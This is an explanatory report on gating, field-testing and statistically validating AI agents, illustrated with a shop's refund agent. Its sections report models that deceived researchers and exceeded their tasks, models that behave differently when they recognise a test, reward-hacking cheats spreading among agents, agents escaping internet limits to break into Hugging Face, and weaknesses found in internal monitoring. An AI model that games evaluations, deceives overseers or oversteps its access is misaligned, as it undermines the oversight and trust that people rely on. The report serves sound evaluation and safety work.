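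No agent has formally passed even R1, the first gate. Angelidis and colleagues reviewed twelve benchmark studies of such agents and found that only one repeated its runs and only three included unanswerable tasks. None reported both the chance of several correct runs in a row and the agent's willingness to decline, and R1 requires both. Declining well seems to be a separate skill from answering well. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while o4-mini rejected 90%. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a gate that measures only accuracy would not show whether they do. For the refund agent, the equivalent of a cloudy image is a claim with no matching order, which it should pass to an employee.

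Task completion rate is also a poor measure. In another of the twelve studies, agents built on one framework completed 79.7% of their tasks but made only 25.4% of their tool calls correctly.

Each of the two schemes has a stage that the other lacks. Angelidis and colleagues don't include red teaming, perhaps because few people would try to deceive a flood-mapping system, but a refund agent will face fraudsters in its first week. Qi and colleagues go straight from shadow mode to a small live release, without a period in which people approve each action. The shop needs both red teaming and this supervised period, which shows how real customers respond to the agent's decisions while somebody can still stop a bad payment.

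### Promotion by correction rate

Supervised work also produces a record of how often people had to correct the agent, and Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, base promotion on it. They grant autonomy skill by skill, so the refund agent might handle lost parcels alone while it still drafts replies about damaged goods. For each skill the agent starts by observing. At L0 it writes drafts in isolation and a person reviews all of them. At L1 a person approves each output before it takes effect, and at L2 the agent acts alone under monitoring. (These labels are unrelated to the L1 to L5 of Feng and colleagues.)

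The measure is the correction rate over a window *W* of consecutive outputs:

ρ(*W*) = (outputs in *W* that a person had to correct) / (all outputs in *W*)

After L0, the agent moves up a tier only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The rate has fallen compared with three windows earlier: ρ(*W*ₜ) < ρ(*W*ₜ₋₃).
2. The rate is low enough: ρ(*W*ₜ) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold set in advance.
3. If the organisation has a validated automatic quality score, a set share of the outputs in the window reaches the required score.
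4. A person has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

The system demotes the skill without authorisation as soon as the correction rate exceeds a separate threshold, or when the cases become too unlike the agent's previous ones. To return, the agent has to meet the conditions for promotion again and get a new authorisation. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because a needless demotion takes up some staff time while a late one costs the shop money.

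Suppose the shop uses windows of 200 refund proposals and sets τ at 3%. At L1 the clerk corrects 24 proposals in the first window, then 16, 11 and 4 in the next three. The rate has fallen from 12% to 2%, below τ, so a manager may authorise L2. If the threshold for demotion is 5% and the shop later finds 11 errors in 200 refunds, the rate is 5.5% and the agent returns to L1 immediately. The gap between 3% and 5% keeps an agent with a rate of about 4% from moving repeatedly between tiers.

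Under these formulas, an agent that needs no corrections in any of the four windows can never be promoted, because zero is not less than zero. The shop could waive the first condition for an agent that has stayed below τ throughout. The rate also weights a clumsy greeting and a payment to a stranger equally. One such payment in 200 refunds is only 0.5%, far below the threshold for demotion. The shop should therefore add a hard limit, like those of Qi and colleagues, and demote the agent after a single payment to the wrong person.

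At L2, people step in only for exceptions, so the correction rate counts only the errors that somebody notices. That rate would tend to fall after promotion even if the agent got no better. To keep it comparable, the shop would have to keep checking a random sample of refunds.

The rate also falls when the reviewer stops paying attention, a more basic weakness that Weber and Taneja acknowledge. Suppose the agent gets 8% of its proposals wrong in every window. The clerk catches all of these errors while alert in the first window, but only a quarter of them when tired in the fourth. The recorded rate drops from 8% to 2%, and the agent qualifies for promotion without having improved. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to check on the reviewer, as Hsu and colleagues do. If the clerk catches a quarter of the planted errors, the shop can divide the 2% by 0.25 to recover the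 true 8%, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

The paper's experiment measured how the quality of written advice changed when the topic shifted, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI judge. It did not test the rules for promotion. The scheme's design is clear, but nobody has yet tried out its thresholds.

Khan and Kumar K S rely less on the reviewer. They propose levels L0 to L4 for coding agents, also with automatic demotion, and base promotion partly on the share of the agent's completion claims that have independent support. In their 45 sessions, the agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files. For 186 of them (57.8%), no check of any kind had run between the edit and the mark. The other 42.2% had some support, but they would require 95% before letting several agents build on each other's work. The share with real support may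 be even lower, because their program counted a check even if the code failed it. All the sessions came from one developer, so the percentages may not apply to other teams, but the method would. The shop can automatically compare each "refund issued" with the payment log, so this check doesn't depend on a reviewer staying alert.

### The weakest link in the evidence

By the time it considers a limited release, the shop has a pile of unequal evidence: thousands of simulated claims, a week of red teaming, perhaps a month in shadow mode. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a rule for what such a pile can support. They start by describing a sandbox as an experiment with eight parts,

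*S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*)

which in the shop would be:

| Part | Meaning | In the shop's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| *U* | System under test | The agent with its model, instructions and tools |
| *E* | Environment | Invented customers and a payment system that moves no money |
| *B* | Boundary | A closed network without real passwords |
| *C* | Conditions the tester can vary | Messages, missing records, slow tools |
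| *M* | Monitoring | A log of every tool call |
| *I* | Means of intervention | A stop switch and a reset |
| *A* | Saved evidence | Logs, test cases and software versions |
| *R* | Remaining risk | Whatever the test left out, such as disputes with card companies |

The list is meant to separate what happened in the sandbox from the conclusions people want to draw from it. For example, a sandbox result might be that the agent never paid more than $200 in 5,000 simulated claims. The deployment claim that the agent is safe to handle refunds follows from this result only under further assumptions, for instance that the simulated customers resemble real ones and that the log captured everything important.

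Singh and colleagues grade the evidence on up to fifteen dimensions, such as reproducibility, containment and the match between sandbox and reality. The grades are Absent, Weak, Moderate and Strong, and unclear evidence counts as Absent. For a deployment claim *D*, Rel(*D*) is the set of dimensions that the claim cannot do without, and *e*(*d*) is the grade of the evidence on dimension *d*. The strongest support that anyone may assert for the claim is then

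*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over all *d* in Rel(*D*)

One of their examples concerns agents much like the shop's. WebArena and ToolSandbox are test environments in which agents use copies of websites and simulated tools. Suppose a developer concludes from a high score there that an agent can safely operate real accounts. With complete logs and fixed versions, observability and reproducibility are Strong. If the tests left out manipulation by outsiders and irreversible actions, the evidence on attacks and on real consequences is Weak. The tests don't show that the permission controls on a real account would hold, so containment is Absent, which makes the claim as a whole Absent too. The developer may still say that the agent completes tasks with the powers it had in the sandbox.

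More of the same evidence doesn't raise the grade. If the shop ran another 100,000 simulated claims, the grade would stay the same, but an afternoon spent testing the spending limit on a real account of its own might raise it. The rule is mainly useful in practice because it shows which gap in the evidence to test next.

The minimum grade limits what a developer may assert about an agent and was never meant to rank agents. It is the same for an agent that has passed everything except a test of real permissions and for one that nobody has tested, though a shop choosing between them would have good reason to prefer the first. Singh and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping the full list of grades next to the minimum, and they say that the minimum is not a probability of safety.

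A harder objection is that the rule could block the tests needed to satisfy it. Strong evidence about real consequences comes only from real use, so a shop that required such evidence before a limited release would never run one. The shop can avoid this problem by making a smaller claim at each gate. Before a limited release, it needs to show only that the release puts no more than 200 customers and $2,000 a day at risk, and that the shop can stop the agent quickly. It doesn't need to show that the agent is safe in general.

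Singh and colleagues allow for this with "guarded claims". If separate software enforces the limit of $2,000 a day, the claim that losses stay below it depends on that software rather than on the agent's judgement, so weak evidence about the agent doesn't undermine the claim. But this guard has to be independent of the agent. If it reads the day's total from a record that the agent writes, the claim still depends on the agent. The guard also doesn't stop the agent from sending a customer's address to a stranger, so that risk needs its own claim and evidence.

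The rule is too lenient in one respect. Someone has to decide which dimensions a claim requires, and a developer in a hurry will find reasons to leave out the one with the bad grade. Singh and colleagues forbid this and want the list to follow from the hazards and the applicable standards, but few standards yet exist for refund agents. Grading also requires judgement. They graded their own examples themselves and ran no new experiments. So the rule works best if someone other than the developer lists the required dimensions before the results come in.

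### A gate that held and a test that wore out

AI companies already use gates on their most capable models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. It tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend. This gate comes earlier than any in the schemes above, which is sensible because a company's own staff are often the first to give a new model real tools.

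On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. The model was also supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so it would have passed a gate that measured only capability.

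The episode shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss because of a test result. It is weaker evidence that the gate works as a fixed rule, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Outsiders can tell whether a company followed a rule or made a judgement call only if it publishes the threshold beforehand.

Tests can also stop being informative, as happened within a year to the simulated company networks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to measure how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are. The model tries to break into each network, and success calls for stricter safeguards, whereas the refund agent earns more freedom by passing. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).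 That version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, and in 3 of 10 attempts it also beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Experts took five months to build it, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. On December 1, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra had beaten Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

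Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three advantages the models had that a real attacker would lack: the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These are good reasons not to conclude that users of the public version can break into a real company. Even so, Zero Energy cannot distinguish the two Astra models from each other or measure a stronger successor, though it did separate them from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. A regime that had written "must not be able to defeat AISI's hardest network" into its top tier would already need a new top tier.

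One remedy is a test that includes tasks current models can't yet solve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes hacking challenges in four grades of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, so the test can still measure progress. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, which shows that human difficulty labels are an unreliable basis for tiers.

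Another remedy is to keep replacing the questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A regime could set rules for renewing a test rather than fix its questions, for example by requiring cases less than three months old and retiring any test that the best models always pass.

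The refund agent's replay pack is still worth running even if every version passes it, because it is meant to catch an update that breaks something. The red team's cases, however, become outdated as fraudsters change their methods, so a pass on last year's frauds doesn't justify letting the agent pay out money today.

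## What a field test is and what laboratory tests miss

A field test is a planned study of ordinary users in real or realistic conditions, run to inform a decision. A limited release of the refund agent reaches real customers, but that alone doesn't make it a field test.

Each part of that definition excludes something. Ordinary users have their own reasons for using the agent, such as a broken kettle, so red teamers don't count. In realistic conditions the agent acts and people respond to what it does, which excludes replay and shadow mode. The plan sets out beforehand what the shop will measure, on how many customers and for how long. The decision must be open, meaning that some possible result would make the shop say no.

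The shop might let the agent settle claims for one customer in fifty for six weeks. It would count payments to the wrong person and complaints that an employee upholds. Before the test began, it would write down the counts at which it would abandon the release.

### Pilots, betas, A/B tests and sandboxes

| Activity | Its purpose | Why it may not be a field test |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | To find out whether an organisation can work with the agent | Often nobody has said what result would count as failure |
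| Beta release | To find faults in a nearly finished product | The users are volunteers, who report only what they notice |
| A/B test | To compare two versions on randomly chosen live users | It shows which version is better, and both may be unsafe |
| Regulatory sandbox | To let a developer test under a regulator's supervision | It is a legal arrangement and may contain any kind of test, or a poor one |
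| Monitoring after release | To catch problems in general use | The shop has already decided to release |

Any of the first four can also be a field test if it meets the definition. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) describes A/B testing as the technology industry's standard way to introduce new features, though each test takes weeks and exposes real customers to a version that may be worse. The shop could do the same by randomly assigning claims to the agent or to staff. It would then know how many customers complain when staff handle the claim, and could avoid blaming the agent for every complaint.

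Whether a company's own staff using an unreleased agent counts as a field test depends on what the company is deciding. If it is deciding whether its staff may use the agent, the staff are the ordinary users. If it is deciding on a public release, they aren't ordinary users, because they know the system's quirks, can ask its makers for help and have little reason to defraud it. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI used 120,000 runs of coding agents by its employees to forecast how the next model would behave inside the company.

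Internal use still deserves a proper test. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators who reach a model only through an external interface cannot see how it interacts with the developer's own systems. An evaluator from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Internal use can also harm outsiders. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access and broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

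A "research preview" sold to subscribers has real users with real tasks, but it is usually a release rather than a field test because no decision depends on the results. It would be a field test if the company published in advance the result that would make it withdraw the product. The subscribers also chose and paid for the product, so they are probably keener and more forgiving than the shop's customers, who wanted refunds and happened to be served by an agent.

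### The argument from transfer

A laboratory test here means any test without real users who respond to the agent, from replay to red teaming. The case for going beyond such tests has three steps:

1. An agent's behaviour depends on its users, its surroundings and the other agents it meets.
2. Laboratory tests fix or fake all of these.
3. So laboratory results may not carry over to real use.

The conclusion is tentative because a fake customer doesn't distort the result if the agent treats it like a real one and gets the same answers a real one would give. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the size of the measured differences between fake and real customers, which varies a good deal.

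### Simulated customers

Hut and Masoero, who work at Amazon, measured how much simulated customers differ from real ones. They used 67 past comparisons from marketing A/B tests on a large shopping site, in which the company had shown each customer either an old or a new advertisement and counted clicks. For each comparison, they created 1,000 AI agents, each with the profile of a real participant. Each agent saw both versions and decided whether to click.

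The simulated customers reacted far too strongly, and the average error was several times the size of a typical measured effect. When Hut and Masoero turned the results into decisions to launch, reject or call the test inconclusive, the simulation led to the same decision as the real experiment 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

The simulation did better at predicting whether a new advertisement would help or hurt, and was right 70% of the time. But always predicting "help" would have been right 57% of the time, and the effects were so small that a second run of the real experiment would have matched the first only about 69% of the time. Since the simulation also tended to predict success, Hut and Masoero don't regard the 70% as clear evidence that it can tell a good advertisement from a bad one.

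Calibration removed much of the exaggeration. The researchers ran the simulation on a period before each test, when they already knew what the real customers had done, and fitted a correction to the difference. On the 16 tests where they tried this, the squared error, after subtracting the noise in the real results, fell by a factor of about 77, which makes the typical error about nine times smaller. This improvement is in the estimated size of the effects, and it doesn't show whether the simulation gets their direction right.

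The study is indirect evidence about the shop, because clicking is much simpler than arguing over a refund. But it does show that a detailed profile of a real person is not enough to reproduce that person's behaviour, even for one yes-or-no choice. The correction also depends on records of real customers, and the shop has records of people arguing with its staff but not yet with its agent.

### Models that recognise a test

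Fake surroundings matter more if the model can tell that they are fake. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

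Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can sort test records from real ones when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. Models that suspect a test also don't always say so. A study in the Transformer Circuits Thread used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations. These showed unspoken awareness of being tested more often in tests than in real traffic, and less often after the researchers made the test inputs more realistic.

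Recognising a test would be harmless if the model then behaved as usual. The evidence on that is mixed, and the effects run in both directions:

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* | One added line stating that the task belongs to a benchmark of agent behaviour | Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs, Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53% |
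| *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* | A notice that safety researchers will review the answer | Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, and qwen3-235B 22 points more likely |
| *SayDo* (2026) | Simulated robot tasks in which the model did or didn't voice suspicion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the suspicious runs and 39% of the others |
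| Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* | Safety tests and comparable real work, for six models | All six did worse in the tests |

The robot result is only a correlation, and the tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed from the rest. The result for Fable 5.2 comes from a deliberate change to the prompt, but peralice did the work in a couple of days and tried adding only one line, picked from an earlier post as the most telling change. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes more direct evidence from an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model voiced less awareness of being tested and misbehaved more.

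Hsu and Arnesen, writing on OpenAI's research blog, offer an explanation that could reconcile some of this. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved the results if the stated purpose was right and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. If they are right, a model's behavior depends more on what it thinks the tester wants than on whether it thinks it is being tested. One run in *SayDo* is consistent with this explanation. The model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation where the correct answer might be to refuse, but it decided that the tester wanted the liquid poured, and poured it.

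Given a test message with a suspicious address, the refund agent might refuse to pay if the model classified the message as a fraud test, and pay if it classified it as a test of friendliness. Neither result would show how the agent behaves in ordinary use. The shop also can't correct its laboratory results by a standard amount, because it doesn't know whether they are too good or too bad.

Developers often don't know how much awareness of a test changes a model's behavior. Anthropic's auditors found that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, those choices changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026)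 reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Agents that copy each other

Most laboratory tests run one agent at a time, but the shop's agent might work beside others, such as one that handles lost parcels, and read the notes they leave on a customer's account. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effects of such contact in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models.

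Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. It could submit correct code and fail that test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which its instructions forbade. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

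Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. They apparently took the record as both permission and a method. Warnings from honest agents worked better. When a team had one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated; one warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2.

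Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Models may rank differently in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

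All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures don't show how often cheating would start or spread in a company. A real incident at OpenAI, in which agents found exploits on a shared message board, doesn't show this either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided that problem by choosing what most agents saw.

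These results are strong evidence that an agent's behaviour can depend on other agents, but poor evidence that finding this out requires a field test, because Vaid found it in a laboratory. The remedy Vaid proposes, letting agents see the graded work of others during evaluations, is also a laboratory one. A field test adds the shop's actual mix of agents and notes, including combinations that no tester thought to build.

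### How much better simulation can do

Defenders of laboratory testing can accept that behaviour depends on the surroundings and still argue that a laboratory can imitate those surroundings well. Their best evidence is OpenAI's method of simulating a release. The company takes recent conversations with its current model, removes the last reply from each, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often the new replies contain misbehaviour. After the release, it measures misbehaviour again in real traffic and compares the two rates.

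Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The method also removed most signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional tests.

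The method has also failed badly. GPT-5.4 was forecast to use a browser as a calculator while falsely presenting this as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories combined, the forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they use tools. If an unreleased model could act on live systems, the test might cause the harm it is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. They then asked another model to tell simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with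 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources.

Models can sometimes recognize a test from its tasks even when the setting is realistic. The UK AI Security Institute built a more realistic setting for its own tests, and models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run there from real use. When asked, they could still identify the alignment tests, because those tasks left an agent alone with a perfect opportunity for sabotage, which real employers rarely do.

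Better simulation can therefore reproduce an agent's surroundings quite well, but it does much less to reproduce its users. Because the method replays old conversations, the customer can't respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from simulating further turns in early trials, but a refund dispute may depend more on the customer's answers than an ordinary chat does. The conversations also come from an earlier release. A company with millions of them can use them to forecast how its next model will behave, but a shop that has never had an agent has nothing comparable to replay. The case for field tests is strongest there, because somebody has to collect the first real evidence.

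### What a field test leaves open

Even a good field test covers only one group of users over one period, so it can miss what customers learn later. If a certain phrase reliably gets a refund, six weeks may be too short for it to reach a discussion forum, and a patient fraudster who hears of the trial will wait until it ends and the agent handles every claim. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel and colleagues call for long-term randomised trials to measure slow effects on users. Such trials would delay a release considerably and could still miss a very rare failure.

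Models also change. Gabriel and colleagues describe a 2023 update to the companion chatbot Replika that replaced the underlying model and blocked erotic role play. Many users were reportedly devastated, and one compared the change to a lobotomy. The company would have learned nothing about this reaction from a field test of the old version. Behaviour can also change while the product name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within a single release than from one model to the next, though adjustments to the system's instructions may explain part of this.

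The model may also notice the trial. Real customers give it fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do, but the agent's instructions could still reveal the trial. The shop should leave out a sentence such as "you are taking part in a trial", because it would resemble the line that cut Fable 5.2's cheating. Even then, the model may suspect a test, since some models do so when there is none. In one part of their study, Li and colleagues found that models labelled real coding sessions as tests about half the time. This is far above OpenAI's 5.4%, perhaps because the questions and the conversations differed.

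The shop can at least check whether its trial was accurate. Before the full release, it can record the rate of wrong payments it expects from the trial, then count wrong payments the same way afterwards, as OpenAI does with its forecasts. If the shop expected one in 2,000 and finds one in 400 in the first months, it should put the agent back under supervision before working out whether the customers, the model or the trial caused the difference.

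## How many trials it takes to show that a failure is rare

At a shop with 20,000 refund claims a month, a six-week trial on one customer in fifty gives the agent about 550 claims. If the agent never pays the wrong person during the trial, the shop can be fairly confident that it makes this mistake less than once in about 180 claims. At full volume, that would still allow more than 100 wrong payments a month.

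### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the agent makes a serious error in one run, such as paying a stranger. If the runs are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The shop looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This gives the rule of three, which is that after *n* runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

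If the shop will tolerate at most one serious error in 100,000 runs, it needs about 300,000 runs without a serious error to show with 95% confidence that the agent meets that limit. That is as many claims as the shop handles in 15 months. For 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6, and the shop needs about 460,000 runs.

The 95% means that if the agent's true error rate is at or above the limit, the rule will approve it at most one time in twenty, which is different from a 95% probability that the agent is safe.

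One serious error raises the number of runs needed. The shop now wants the number at which an agent at the limit would have only a 5% chance of making one error or none. If *m* = *np* is the expected number of errors, that chance is about e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is 4.74. The shop therefore needs about 474,000 runs. The same method gives the other rows:

| Serious errors allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 200,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 1,000,000 |
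|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 775,000 | 46% | 99% |

Requiring zero failures rejects many good agents. An agent whose failure rate is half the limit will usually fail the test, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit will fail it about a quarter of the time. Allowing a few failures rejects fewer good agents but takes more runs.

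The shop has to choose its row before it starts testing. If it plans for 300,000 runs, sees an error and then extends the test to 474,000, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass. Its chance of approval rises from 5% to about 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the common requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The requirement is still reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would have about a 10% chance of at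 least one such failure in 30 years.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because longer testing brings diminishing returns. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and repairs, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

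A repair also makes the earlier trials weaker evidence, since it may introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except another long run without trouble. The figure of 474,000 therefore holds only if the shop does not change the agent after its one error. If someone rewrites the agent's instructions, the cautious course is to restart the count of trials from zero.

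Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on what tests can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. They reject some readers' view that the 1993 paper set a fixed limit. They add that cheap computers now allow far more simulated runs, but that the doubt then shifts to the simulation and the program that judges the results. If the shop's checking program cannot recognise a disclosed address, 300,000 runs without a recorded disclosure are no evidence that disclosures are rare.

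*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would require 3.9 million miles without one, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

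Testing requires the fewest miles when no deaths occur. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were truly 20% safer than human drivers, the developer would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, or about 500 years with the same fleet.

This matters to a shop that wants to know whether the agent is better than its staff. Suppose the staff make a serious error once in 100,000 claims and the agent's true rate is 20% lower. The shop would need about 12 million runs to show the difference, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula. That is about 40 times as many as it would need to show, without a failure, that the agent's rate is below 1 in 100,000.

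### Runs that resemble each other

Few shops can find 300,000 separate customers for a test, so they will be tempted to reuse the same people. If 1,000 users make 300 runs each, the runs are not independent, because a user who shares a name with another customer may trigger the same error repeatedly.

Statisticians describe this with a within-user correlation, ρ. It is 0 if a user's runs are independent and 1 if they all go the same way. With *m* runs per user, the effective sample size is roughly

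*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.01, the shop's 300,000 runs are equivalent to about 300,000/(1 + 299 × 0.01), or 75,000, independent runs. If none of the 300,000 runs fails, the results support an upper limit on the failure rate of only 1 in 25,000.

A correlation of 0.01 is large when errors are rare. Once a user has had one serious error, each of that user's other runs has about a 1% chance of another, which is a thousand times the limit of 1 in 100,000. A shop that has had one error should therefore expect about three more in its other 299 runs. Because errors are concentrated among a few users, a test can easily miss the users who have them.

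The formula is approximate because it describes the precision of an average, whereas the chance of seeing no errors depends on how errors are spread among users. For example, suppose a small group of users has an error in 1% of runs and nobody else ever has one. The correlation is again about 0.01, but an exact calculation gives a limit of about 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 25,000.

Adding users helps much more than adding runs per user. To match 300,000 independent runs, the shop would need about 4,000 users at 300 runs each, or 1.2 million runs in total. At 10 runs each, it would need about 33,000 users but only 327,000 runs. With only 1,000 users, it could never reach the equivalent of 300,000 independent runs, because the effective sample cannot exceed 1,000/0.01, or 100,000, no matter how many runs each user does.

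The value of 0.01 is an assumption, and it may be optimistic. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. Among the 12 best models, the correlation within a family was between 0.09 and 0.20. They treat this as weak, and it is weak in a family of four, but in groups of 300 a correlation of 0.1 would make 300,000 runs equivalent to fewer than 10,000 independent ones. Their figures don't carry over directly to the shop, because the families group questions rather than users, the models worked without tools, and they chose questions that had already made some model fail.

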